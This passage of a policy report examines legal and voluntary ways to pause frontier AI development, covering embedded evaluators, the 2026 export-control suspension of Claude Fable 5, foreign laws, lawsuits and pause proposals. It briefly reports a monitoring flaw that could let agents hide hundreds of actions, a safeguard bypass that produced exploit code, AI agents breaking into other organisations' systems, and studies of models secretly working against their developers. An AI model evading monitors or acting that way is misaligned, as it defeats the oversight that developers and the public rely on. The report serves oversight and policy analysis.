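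Stopping may also benefit a company. Amodei argues that responsible behaviour attracts talented staff, and that rivals then copy it to compete for them. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them. If he is right, a pause would harm a company less than it appears to, and rivals might pause too. But thezvi suspects that some candidates name a safety practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. The effect also depends on Anthropic remaining an attractive employer, which would be harder if a long halt left it well behind.

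### The evaluators inside

Embedded evaluators could address some of the complaints about invisible pauses, because an outsider with an employee's access could see whether a run had started. The first trial at OpenAI gave evaluators far less access than that. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to examine the company's monitoring system. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that staff accompanied both researchers on site and that the devices OpenAI lent them stayed on the premises.

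The evaluators still found serious faults, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The company could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not disclose what it had removed. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the faults affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. The trial shows that even brief access can uncover problems the company has missed, but not that outsiders could prove a company had kept its word.

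Anthropic controversially named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and agreed to pay for the work. The two companies already ran a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the developers they assess.

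Anthropic's arrangement with METR, announced on 15 October, is much stronger. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees have office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. METR can publish its findings without permission. Anthropic can remove only a few kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of how its models are built. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* adds that METR may tell the public what kind of information Anthropic removed and whether METR thinks the removal was justified.

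METR is so far the only evaluator with that much access. Others, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, do narrower reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. thezvi also reports that developers grant less than the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. That is a reasonable worry, since an evaluator who learns how a company trains its models could later work for a competitor. But the same worry gives the company a legitimate reason to hide things an evaluator might need to see.

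OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of evaluators but concluded that the terms did not meet Altman's September pledge to match Anthropic's commitment. Under its agreement, Apollo will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months to study whether models could secretly work against the company. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but it cannot ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable.

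The rules are tighter for what employees tell Apollo, which it can publish only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. So if an employee told Apollo that a paused run had quietly restarted, Apollo could not publish the claim without OpenAI's confirmation or independent evidence. Apollo's assignment is to study how models behave, not whether the company has kept to a pause.

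## What can governments order today?

Unlike an embedded evaluator, a government can order a company to act and punish it for refusing. In June 2026, a letter from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models for all customers worldwide the same day.

That letter was about who could use the models and did not require Anthropic to stop training. Few laws anywhere let an official require that. Most AI laws take effect when a model goes on sale and don't cover its earlier use inside the company. The table lists the strongest order or penalty available to each government.

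| Government | Who acts | Strongest step | Stage it reaches | Evidence needed | Used on a frontier developer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Commerce Secretary | Require a licence before foreigners use a model | Release, and internal use by foreign staff | An official finding of a national security risk | Yes, in June 2026 |
| California | Attorney general | Seek a fine of up to $1 million per violation | Release and some internal use | A breach of the law or of the developer's own framework | No case known |
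| New York | Attorney general, from January 2027 | Seek a fine of up to $1 million, then $3 million | Mainly release | A breach of the law | Not yet in force |
| European Union | European Commission | Restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Release | Grounds for finding the step "necessary and appropriate" | No public order known |
| China | Cyberspace Administration | Refuse to register a service, or suspend it | Public release | A failed security assessment or illegal content | Registration is routine |
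| United Kingdom | Ministers | Ban an activity for up to 30 days | Any stage, on British soil | An emergency that threatens serious damage | Never |

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They were the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was open to everyone, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity work. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US government requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, even one of its own employees in the United States. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had signed the letter, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In it, the government threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties," the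 Miami Herald reported.

This order still allowed Americans to use both models. But Anthropic had no reliable way to immediately check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by researchers at Amazon who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. If that is right, attackers could get elsewhere whatever they lost when Fable was withdrawn. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion, but it named the models, so others could check.

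Jeffrey Kessler gave the government's account to a House committee in July (S&P Global, 2026). He runs the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that handles export controls. Kessler would not confirm a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised the matter with the White House. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He said such assessments were the job of another part of Commerce, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. By Anthropic's account, researchers from that centre later tested Fable's original and improved safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

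Lutnick ordered the suspension in response to a bypass that Amazon's researchers had reported. It is much less clear whether the bypass was dangerous enough to justify the order. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that evening, complained that the company had received only verbal evidence and argued that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments."

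The two sides negotiated for about two weeks. On 26 June Lutnick allowed some trusted partners to use Mythos again, and on 30 June Commerce dropped the licence requirement for both models. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company also promised officials earlier access to future models. Fable returned on 1 July, after about 18 days. Lutnick wrote that his office had worked with Anthropic to approve it and "strengthen America's leadership in AI," according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

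### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, with which BIS privately tells one company that it needs a licence for something. Just Security notes that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China. BIS can send them quickly because it doesn't need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) called Lutnick's letter the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

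The order's legal basis was shaky. Lutnick relied partly on a rule about military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia, yet his order covered foreigners of every nationality. He also cited a law that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* raises a more basic difficulty. Someone who sends a prompt to Fable gets back an answer but never receives the model. BIS had said in three published opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export. A bill to let BIS control remote access was still before Congress, and Mayer Brown took the bill as a sign that lawmakers thought BIS lacked that power.

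Commerce could reply that access alone might let a foreign rival copy Fable by distillation. The essay answers that people can also, with a lot of effort, reconstruct a program's source code from the finished program, yet export rules don't treat showing the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

Legion LegalTech, a customer with staff in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. Commerce lifted the requirement a week later, so a judge had much less reason to decide the question. The department could therefore impose such a requirement again. Kessler told the committee that developers now know BIS has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models." Although its authority was doubtful, Commerce had a great deal of power in practice, since Anthropic immediately obeyed an order it thought was wrong.

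### Could Washington stop a training run?

Export controls are poorly suited to stopping a capability race, because an American company can train a model in an American data centre, with American staff, without exporting anything. The controls might apply to foreign staff, since letting a foreign employee handle a model's weights is much more like an export than letting a customer ask the model questions. A developer that had to lock its foreign researchers out of its newest model might work far more slowly, but it could continue.

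The same controls can affect training in other countries. American rules already restrict sales of advanced chips to China, with the stated aim of limiting its ability to develop AI. These restrictions slow a rival's development but don't stop it. Export rules generally don't cover software that anyone can download, so they would do little to restrict an open-weight model after its release.

LawAI, a legal research group, reviewed the other federal powers in a memo written before the Fable order. It gave a short answer of "no" to whether existing law could support a full licensing system for frontier AI. It thought the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence, was among the more promising partial tools.

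The Defense Production Act allows the president to put government contracts ahead of private ones and to allocate materials and facilities. A president could try to give scarce chips only to developers that met safety conditions, or order the others to put different work ahead of dangerous models. LawAI considered this an unprecedentedly aggressive use of the act, and unlikely. No president has used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War, and during the Covid-19 pandemic the government used the act to get more masks and ventilators made, not to prevent production. The act was due to expire in September 2025, so any order now would depend on Congress having renewed it.

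Two other parts of the act are more useful. One lets the government demand information, and the Biden administration used it in 2024 to make developers report on their training and safety tests. The other protects companies from antitrust suits when they carry out a voluntary agreement that the president has approved. LawAI suggested that such an agreement could include a pause in training or a set pace for larger runs. The protection would remove one legal risk for rivals that wanted to stop together, but it would not force anyone to stop.

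Emergency economic powers fit even less well. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president who has declared an emergency block or regulate dealings in which foreigners have an interest. The act requires the threat to come largely from abroad, whereas the danger in a training run comes from an American company's own work. A president might cite the company's foreign investors to justify using the act, but a court could easily see that as a pretext. The Harvard Law Review essay adds that the act exempts "informational materials," which might include a model and its answers.

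The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive or unfair business practices. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause consumers serious harm, they can't reasonably avoid that harm, and the practice's benefits don't outweigh it. The commission has made companies delete models built on data they obtained improperly, and it can ask a federal court for an urgent order. In principle, it could argue that training a dangerous model is unfair to everyone the model might harm. It would have an easier case against a company that announced a pause and secretly kept training, because it would only have to show that the company misled people.

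### Voluntary testing and the White House accord

Ten days before the Fable order, Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary government testing of new models. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models have advanced enough cyber skills to count as "covered frontier models." Developers can then let the government test such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Under its terms, the signed order can't be read as authorizing compulsory licensing.

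The detailed framework followed in August, after a White House meeting with the main developers. Officials did not publish it (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). A voluntary scheme can still influence developers when the government has recently shown what other steps it might take. In late June, while Anthropic was negotiating over Fable, OpenAI agreed to a government request to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved customers.

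Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It is one page long and concerns AI in general, since Trump prefers the term "super intelligence." The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes much of the text. Each company agreed to four layers of control:

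- It will monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and make sure they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways."
- An internal team will check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator will assess the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board will receive the reports and make sure the company deals with whatever they reveal.

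The first layer covers training, which most laws do not. But none of the four layers requires a company to stop while it fixes a problem, and the accord sets no conditions that would trigger a halt. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that there is no government-appointed auditor or common testing method. A board committee may also do little to restrain a company whose founder can replace the directors.

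The accord has no legal force or penalties, and Trump called it "morally binding." MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026) quotes Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, who objected that the accord lets companies "define what counts as safety." The signers accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. Until then, the accord's main legal use may be as a public promise, because the Federal Trade Commission or a state could accuse a company of deception if it claimed to have these controls and didn't.

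### What state laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it imposes its strictest requirements on those with over $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state's emergency office, and send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from internal use. The last requirement is unusual because it covers models that have not been released to customers.

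No official can order a halt under SB 53, but the attorney general can seek a fine if a large developer doesn't follow its own framework. If a framework requires a pause at a certain test score and the company ignores it, the company has broken state law. But the maximum fine of $1 million per violation is tiny for these companies, and a developer can lawfully rewrite its framework as long as it publishes the change and its reasons. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, California was left with no such promise to enforce.

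New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and resembles California's law, but gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. The legislature's original version would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which would have come close to a power to stop a release. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after negotiating amendments that removed the ban.

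Two attorneys general set terms for OpenAI's reorganisation that give states more leverage over it than over its competitors, but those terms don't include a power to halt training. State laws also face federal pressure. Lathrop GPM (2026) links Trump's June order to one from December 2025 that aimed to override state AI laws. A president can't repeal a state law, but his administration can challenge it in court, which may discourage states from passing tougher ones.

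### Europe can take a model off the market

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The European Commission gained the power to enforce those rules on 2 August 2026. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk," which the law presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents.

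The Commission acts through its AI Office, and its powers build on one another:

1. It can demand documents and information.
2. If these aren't enough, or if it suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask for access to the model, including its source code. A panel of scientists can prompt an investigation by sending a formal alert.
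3. It can request that the developer comply with its duties or reduce a serious risk.
4. It can request that the developer restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

Although the legal term is "request," a developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum fine would be €1.5 billion. The same maximum applies to refusing access or giving false information. The developer can challenge the Commission in the EU's courts.

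This is a much firmer basis for stopping a release than Lutnick's letter, because it sets out the steps and legally defines the danger. It gives less control over training. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the computing threshold, which can happen before training ends. But the act excludes research and development before a model reaches the market. Its preamble also exempts models used purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others. A regulator might argue that a model used to build the next product is essential to that product, but no court has settled this.

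An American developer could therefore respond to a withdrawal order by leaving the European market and continuing to train in the United States. It would lose a lot of revenue, which might make it negotiate, but it might instead decide that falling behind its competitors would be worse.

### China's registration rules

China requires official approval before many AI services can open to the public. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company whose generative AI service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice this works like a licence. Regulators have registered hundreds of services, and they can require information about a model's training data and order a company to suspend a service that breaks the rules.

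The assessments deal largely with illegal or politically unacceptable content. A regulator that tests whether a chatbot criticises the Communist Party may learn little about whether the chatbot could escape its developer's control. The 2023 rules also exempt research and internal use, so a company can train a powerful model and use it for its own research without registering it.

But Chinese officials depend less on these rules than American officials do on theirs. In November 2020, regulators halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, a financial technology company, two days before trading was due to begin. A government that can do that could probably stop a training run with a private instruction, even if no published rule gave it that power. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether it had done so.

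### Britain has a testing institute but no frontier law

Much of Google DeepMind is based in the United Kingdom, as is the AI Security Institute, one of the most experienced government testers of frontier models. The institute tests models by agreement with their developers and cannot force developers to hand over a model or delay its release. The government promised in July 2024 to legislate on the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill by autumn 2026.

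British ministers have a general emergency power under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. They can make temporary regulations, including bans on specified activities, when an event threatens serious damage to people, the environment or national security. The event must be happening or about to happen, and the regulations must be proportionate. They lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days even if it does. As written, this power would suit a short halt to training better than anything in American federal law, but no government has ever used it, and it would cover only work done in Britain. Ministers would also have to recognise the emergency in time to act.

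### Asking a court to halt development

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. The groups want a judge to bar the companies from developing or releasing new models, but existing products would stay available, according to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*. They allege unfair business practices and a public nuisance, meaning harm to the public's health or use of property. They point to agents that broke into other organisations' systems. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* reports that they also cite the danger of recursive self-improvement and warnings from the companies' executives, including Amodei's suggestion in 2025 of a 25% chance of disastrous outcomes.

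A court order against all five would bind the main American developers at once, which no board can do, but it would not bind Chinese developers.

The plaintiffs have a hard case to make. Under California law, private groups that sue over unfair competition must have lost money or property themselves. In a public nuisance case, they must show an injury different in kind from everyone else's, and human extinction would injure everyone. The break-ins may help their case more, because they harmed particular victims. A judge would then have to decide whether past break-ins and executives' warnings justify stopping an entire industry, when a narrower order about testing might prevent the same harm.

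States don't face the same obstacles, and several have filed suits of their own against OpenAI. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* describes two efforts:

- Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued in June over ChatGPT's alleged harm to children. In September he asked the judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and the request was still pending in mid-November.
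- Eight states sued in October, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others. They want fines and an order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that these share human values.

The order the eight states want comes closer than any other in these cases to limiting recursive self-improvement. It might amount to an indefinite ban, since alignment is still unsolved, but it would apply only to OpenAI. An OpenAI spokesperson objected to Florida's request on similar grounds, calling for policies that cover the whole industry and "not just one company."

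### Instructions to win

The officials who hold these powers also have instructions to speed up AI. One of Trump's first orders on AI, in January 2025, made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance," and his administration titled its action plan that July *Winning the Race*. The June 2026 order on testing frontier models opens with a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation." In October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) reports that the force's job is to ensure that the United States "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence." The force must also report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days.

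In 2017, China's government set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. Its "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 aims for very wide use of AI across the economy within a few years. These targets encourage companies to build and sell AI quickly, but they are mostly about the use of AI and don't show that the government is racing to superintelligence.

The American government has pressured Anthropic both to loosen its safeguards and to tighten them. In February 2026, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to provide a model without safeguards against use in mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. In June, the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models because their safeguards seemed too weak. Both decisions are consistent with a mandate to strengthen the United States against foreign rivals by giving its own forces more access to the technology and everyone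 else's less.

An official with that mandate can stop a release by arguing that it would help an enemy. Halting training at an American company is much harder to justify, because it would give foreign rivals time to catch up. The official would have to persuade the president that the model endangered the United States more than losing part of the country's lead would.

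## What powers to stop AI development are proposed?

American and European officials have few clear powers over a model before its developer releases it. On 30 November 2026, Amodei and OpenAI each proposed limits that would apply before release. Two members of Congress want to ban superintelligence, and outside researchers have drawn up plans to delay it or to put a board in charge of a government project to build advanced AI.

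| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | What stops | Who has to prove their case | What it leaves alone | How the halt ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's waiting period | A large advance at the frontier | The law, though an agency can extend the wait | Use of the new model to improve later ones | Nobody, for the basic wait | Other uses of the model | After 60 to 90 days, unless extended |
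| Amodei's safety standards | A model reaches a set level without matching safeguards | Public authorities | Training or deployment | Authorities, who have to find a shortfall | Developers far from the frontier | The safeguards catch up |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage | A federal judge | Release | The Commerce Department | Training | Presumably by order of the judge |
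| OpenAI's capability limits | Thresholds that nobody has set yet | Nobody named | Progress past a threshold | Developers | Progress below it | Developers show that their safeguards are sufficient |
| Ban on superintelligence | The law takes effect | A new federal department | Advanced development for a time, superintelligence for good | Developers, who need approval | Less advanced AI | The department sets rules; the ban stays |
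| Delay to 2040 | A deal made in advance | Governments | Fast progress | Developers, who open their work to outsiders | Slow progress | Gradually, over a decade or so |
| Board of a government project | Each new stage, or a report of danger | The board | The project's next step | The project's technical staff | Work outside the project | The board accepts the evidence of safety |

### Amodei's five principles

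In June 2026, Amodei had asked for mandatory tests for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported. His November essay covers more of a model's life. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out the five rules he wants for companies at or near the frontier:

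1. Companies would assess a new frontier model's risks when they start training it and when they start using it internally, as well as before release. They would also disclose serious incidents.
2. A government agency, or outsiders it had approved, would test models and audit companies. If a model posed an unacceptable risk to society, authorities could follow a set procedure to block its release, training or internal use.
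3. Embedded evaluators would check the company's safety work from inside.
4. A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and an agency could extend the wait.
5. Authorities could block the training or deployment of a model that reached a given level of capability without meeting the safety and security standards for that level.

The rules Amodei proposes on testing and on safety standards would both let authorities halt training, which no American law clearly does now. To halt training under the testing rule, authorities would have to judge how dangerous a particular model was. The safety standards would be set in advance, so authorities would only need to find that a model fell short of them.

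Company reports are a weak basis for either judgment. thezvi supports the call for risk assessments but thinks a determined company could probably game any requirement. He notes that Anthropic already keeps a compliance document for California's law alongside its own safety policy, and thinks companies will write one version for the regulator and another "for real." Outside auditors and embedded evaluators would help if they could see the version staff actually use.

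### What would a 75-day wait do?

Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. He says it "limits the speed of the AI automation loop" (quoted by Gupta in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*).

Suppose a developer takes 120 days to produce each generation of model and cannot start on the next without help from the newest one. A 75-day wait, the middle of Amodei's range, would lengthen the cycle to 195 days and reduce the rate from about 3.0 generations a year to 1.9, a 38% drop. A 60-day wait would reduce the rate by 33%, and a 90-day wait by 43%.

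The wait would matter more if AI made research faster. If the work on each generation took only 30 days, the developer could produce about twelve generations a year without the rule, but only three or four with it. Even if the work took no time, the rule would limit the developer to about five a year.

But five is still more than three in the example, which supports an objection from Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI. He said nothing Amodei proposes would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating from where it is today," according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Amodei's plan lets an agency extend the wait, but its officials would have to choose to do so, probably over the company's objections.

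The 38% fall also assumes that the developer makes no progress while it waits. Its staff could carry on with the previous model. If they worked half as fast with it, they would get 37.5 days' worth of work done during the wait. The cycle would then last 157.5 days, and the rate would fall by only 24%.

An exemption for safety work would weaken the rule further, because some of that work would also make the next model more capable. Anthropic's 14-day version has such an exemption, and Congress might copy it. If the exempt work supplied another quarter of the progress the developer would normally make during the wait, the cycle would shrink to about 139 days and the fall would shrink to 14%.

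A developer could also alternate between two projects, working on each for 120 days at a time. When its staff returned to the first project, that project's latest model would be 120 days old, and the rule would allow them to use it. The company would never have to stand idle and would still finish a model every 120 days. But the rule would slow recursive self-improvement, because each model would build mainly on the one before last, and a full cycle could take up to 240 days.

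The wait applies only after a large advance, so a developer could avoid it by releasing improvements in steps too small to count. Regulators could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that went through a full wait.

### Who has to prove what?

When nobody can establish scientifically whether a model is safe, whoever has the burden of proof is likely to lose. For example, if the best available tests leave a 5% chance that a model would escape its developer's control, a judge who needs proof of danger to block it would probably let it go ahead, but a board that needs proof of safety to approve it would probably stop it.

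In October 2026, a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress reached the press. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*, an independent evaluator would have 72 hours to report a risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control could kill or injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. The Commerce Department would then have to take the evidence to a federal judge in Washington, who would decide whether to halt the model's release. No other federal agency could order a halt.

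Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, told critics that Anthropic's draft bill didn't include everything the company wanted, partly because some of Amodei's ideas on pacing were too new to put into legal language. He also promised to revise the section that would override state laws. thezvi, who reproduced the statement in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, was unconvinced, arguing that a company that circulates a bill is asking for what is in it.

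Charlie Bullock of LawAI agreed with much of Amodei's November essay but said that this draft was the only federal bill Anthropic had supported. His suggestion, quoted in Common Dreams, is to write the strong bill that the essay describes and see whether Anthropic backs it.

The draft is also relevant to the fear that large companies will capture regulation. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argued that incumbents with many lawyers would write the rules and shut out newcomers, Freedom Bunker reported. Amodei's rules would spare small companies that work far from the frontier but would burden a newcomer that reached it. The leaked draft points to a different kind of capture, in which a leading company helps write a law too weak to stop that company.

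Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that studies where AI is heading, fear that Amodei's plan would have a similar result. They argue that nobody can reliably predict a model's dangers, so judging models case by case would let companies continue dangerous development with "a stamp of approval."

In passages that thezvi quotes, part of Amodei's answer is that his law should leave states free to go further in most areas and keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have followed the new rules. States and courts could then still act if companies captured the federal regulator. But a lawsuit comes after the harm, so it is a poor remedy for a catastrophe.

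Le Pogam also objected that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who could switch it off. This is a fair worry after Lutnick's order against Fable and Mythos, but he acted under an export rule that was never meant for that purpose. A law with a defined procedure and a judge would make abuse harder. It would also slow an urgent halt, unless officials could issue a temporary order first and defend it in court afterwards.

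### OpenAI's limits on superintelligence

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman proposed two principles: there should be changing limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and developers should have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before they pass each capability threshold. They argued that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond their understanding.

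They did not give a number for the limit or say who would enforce it. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reported that Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot. The two men did say that the first threshold should test whether people can still monitor what a model is doing. They also suggested perplexity, used alongside other tests, as the most promising way to measure capability.

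Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower number means better predictions. Developers split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If it gives the correct token a probability of 1/2 in one place and 1/8 in another, the geometric mean of those probabilities is 1/4, and the perplexity is the reciprocal, 4. A model choosing at random between four equally likely tokens each time would have the same perplexity.

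OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, measured on its internal computer code. The scores below come from Pachocki's account in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The last column converts them into an average probability for the correct token, assuming he used natural logarithms.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Average probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT | about 0.99 | 37% |
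| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began producing major results in mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a prediction score that their models will not go beyond until developers can understand and monitor AI better, because small improvements in prediction have come with very large changes in what models can do. One possible condition for raising the limit is a successor to the current method of reading a model's written reasoning. He did not set an initial limit or a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

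The measure is practical for a halt because a developer can check it repeatedly during pre-training and stop when the model reaches the limit. It may also be a better guide than the amount of computing power. A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity and quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, said that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computers more efficiently. A rule based only on the number of computing operations would not account for these efficiency gains.

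The main weakness of a perplexity limit is that it covers only pre-training. Training a model to reason step by step can make it far more capable without changing its perplexity, as Pachocki acknowledges. On OpenAI's graph, thezvi found little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although almost three years of progress separated them. A limit set slightly beyond GPT-4 would have allowed nearly all of that progress.

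Scores from different companies are also hard to compare, because companies use different training data and split text into tokens differently. If a developer split the same text into 10% more tokens and its model predicted the whole text equally well, a log-perplexity of 0.99 would fall to 0.90, a drop larger than the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A developer close to a limit would want a worse score, and could get one by using longer tokens or testing the model on unfamiliar text.

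Outsiders could prevent the simplest tricks by choosing a hidden text and measuring perplexity per character. Pachocki thinks companies can find ways to compare their models if they agree to be open. But no text is perfectly predictable, and nobody knows the lowest perplexity a model could reach. He warns that near this minimum, a small drop in perplexity would mean a larger leap in intelligence, so a slightly looser limit might allow a much more capable model.

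### A ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much stricter bill in September 2026. The bill, summarized in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would permanently outlaw superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department has rules and a process for reviewing models. Developers would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems. People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies a "corporate death penalty."

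The ban's scope would depend on the definition of superintelligence, which the sponsors have described in two ways. Their summary includes AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The press release reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* describes superintelligence as AI that exceeds human performance across most domains. A regulator could plausibly apply the summary's broader wording to models that already exist. Both versions also cover AI capable of disempowering humanity, a capability nobody could safely test by experiment.

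Casar said the bill would also immediately halt AI's capacity "to develop new AI instead of humans." That would ban full recursive self-improvement, whereas Amodei proposes limiting its speed.

The pause would end once the new department was running and had written its rules, so a president who disliked the pause could end it quickly by appointing someone to write weak rules. The permanent ban would be harder to avoid, but the same department would decide which models it covered.

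Some employees of frontier developers support the bill. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, as saying that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games." Amodei's objection that authoritarian states might build AI first also applies to this bill. Its sponsors accept that one country's ban isn't enough, and the bill would make international agreements official American policy.

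### What can Congress pass?

A less drastic bill from July 2026, backed by Representative Ted Lieu, would give the government a right to switch AI off, according to Mandiner's *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (2026). Companies would have to report incidents and prepare responses ranging from an initial slowdown to a complete shutdown. Lieu argued that the Commerce Department had awkwardly used an export law against Anthropic's models because it had no better option. In September, ten House members from both parties urged their leaders to speed up pending AI oversight bills, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

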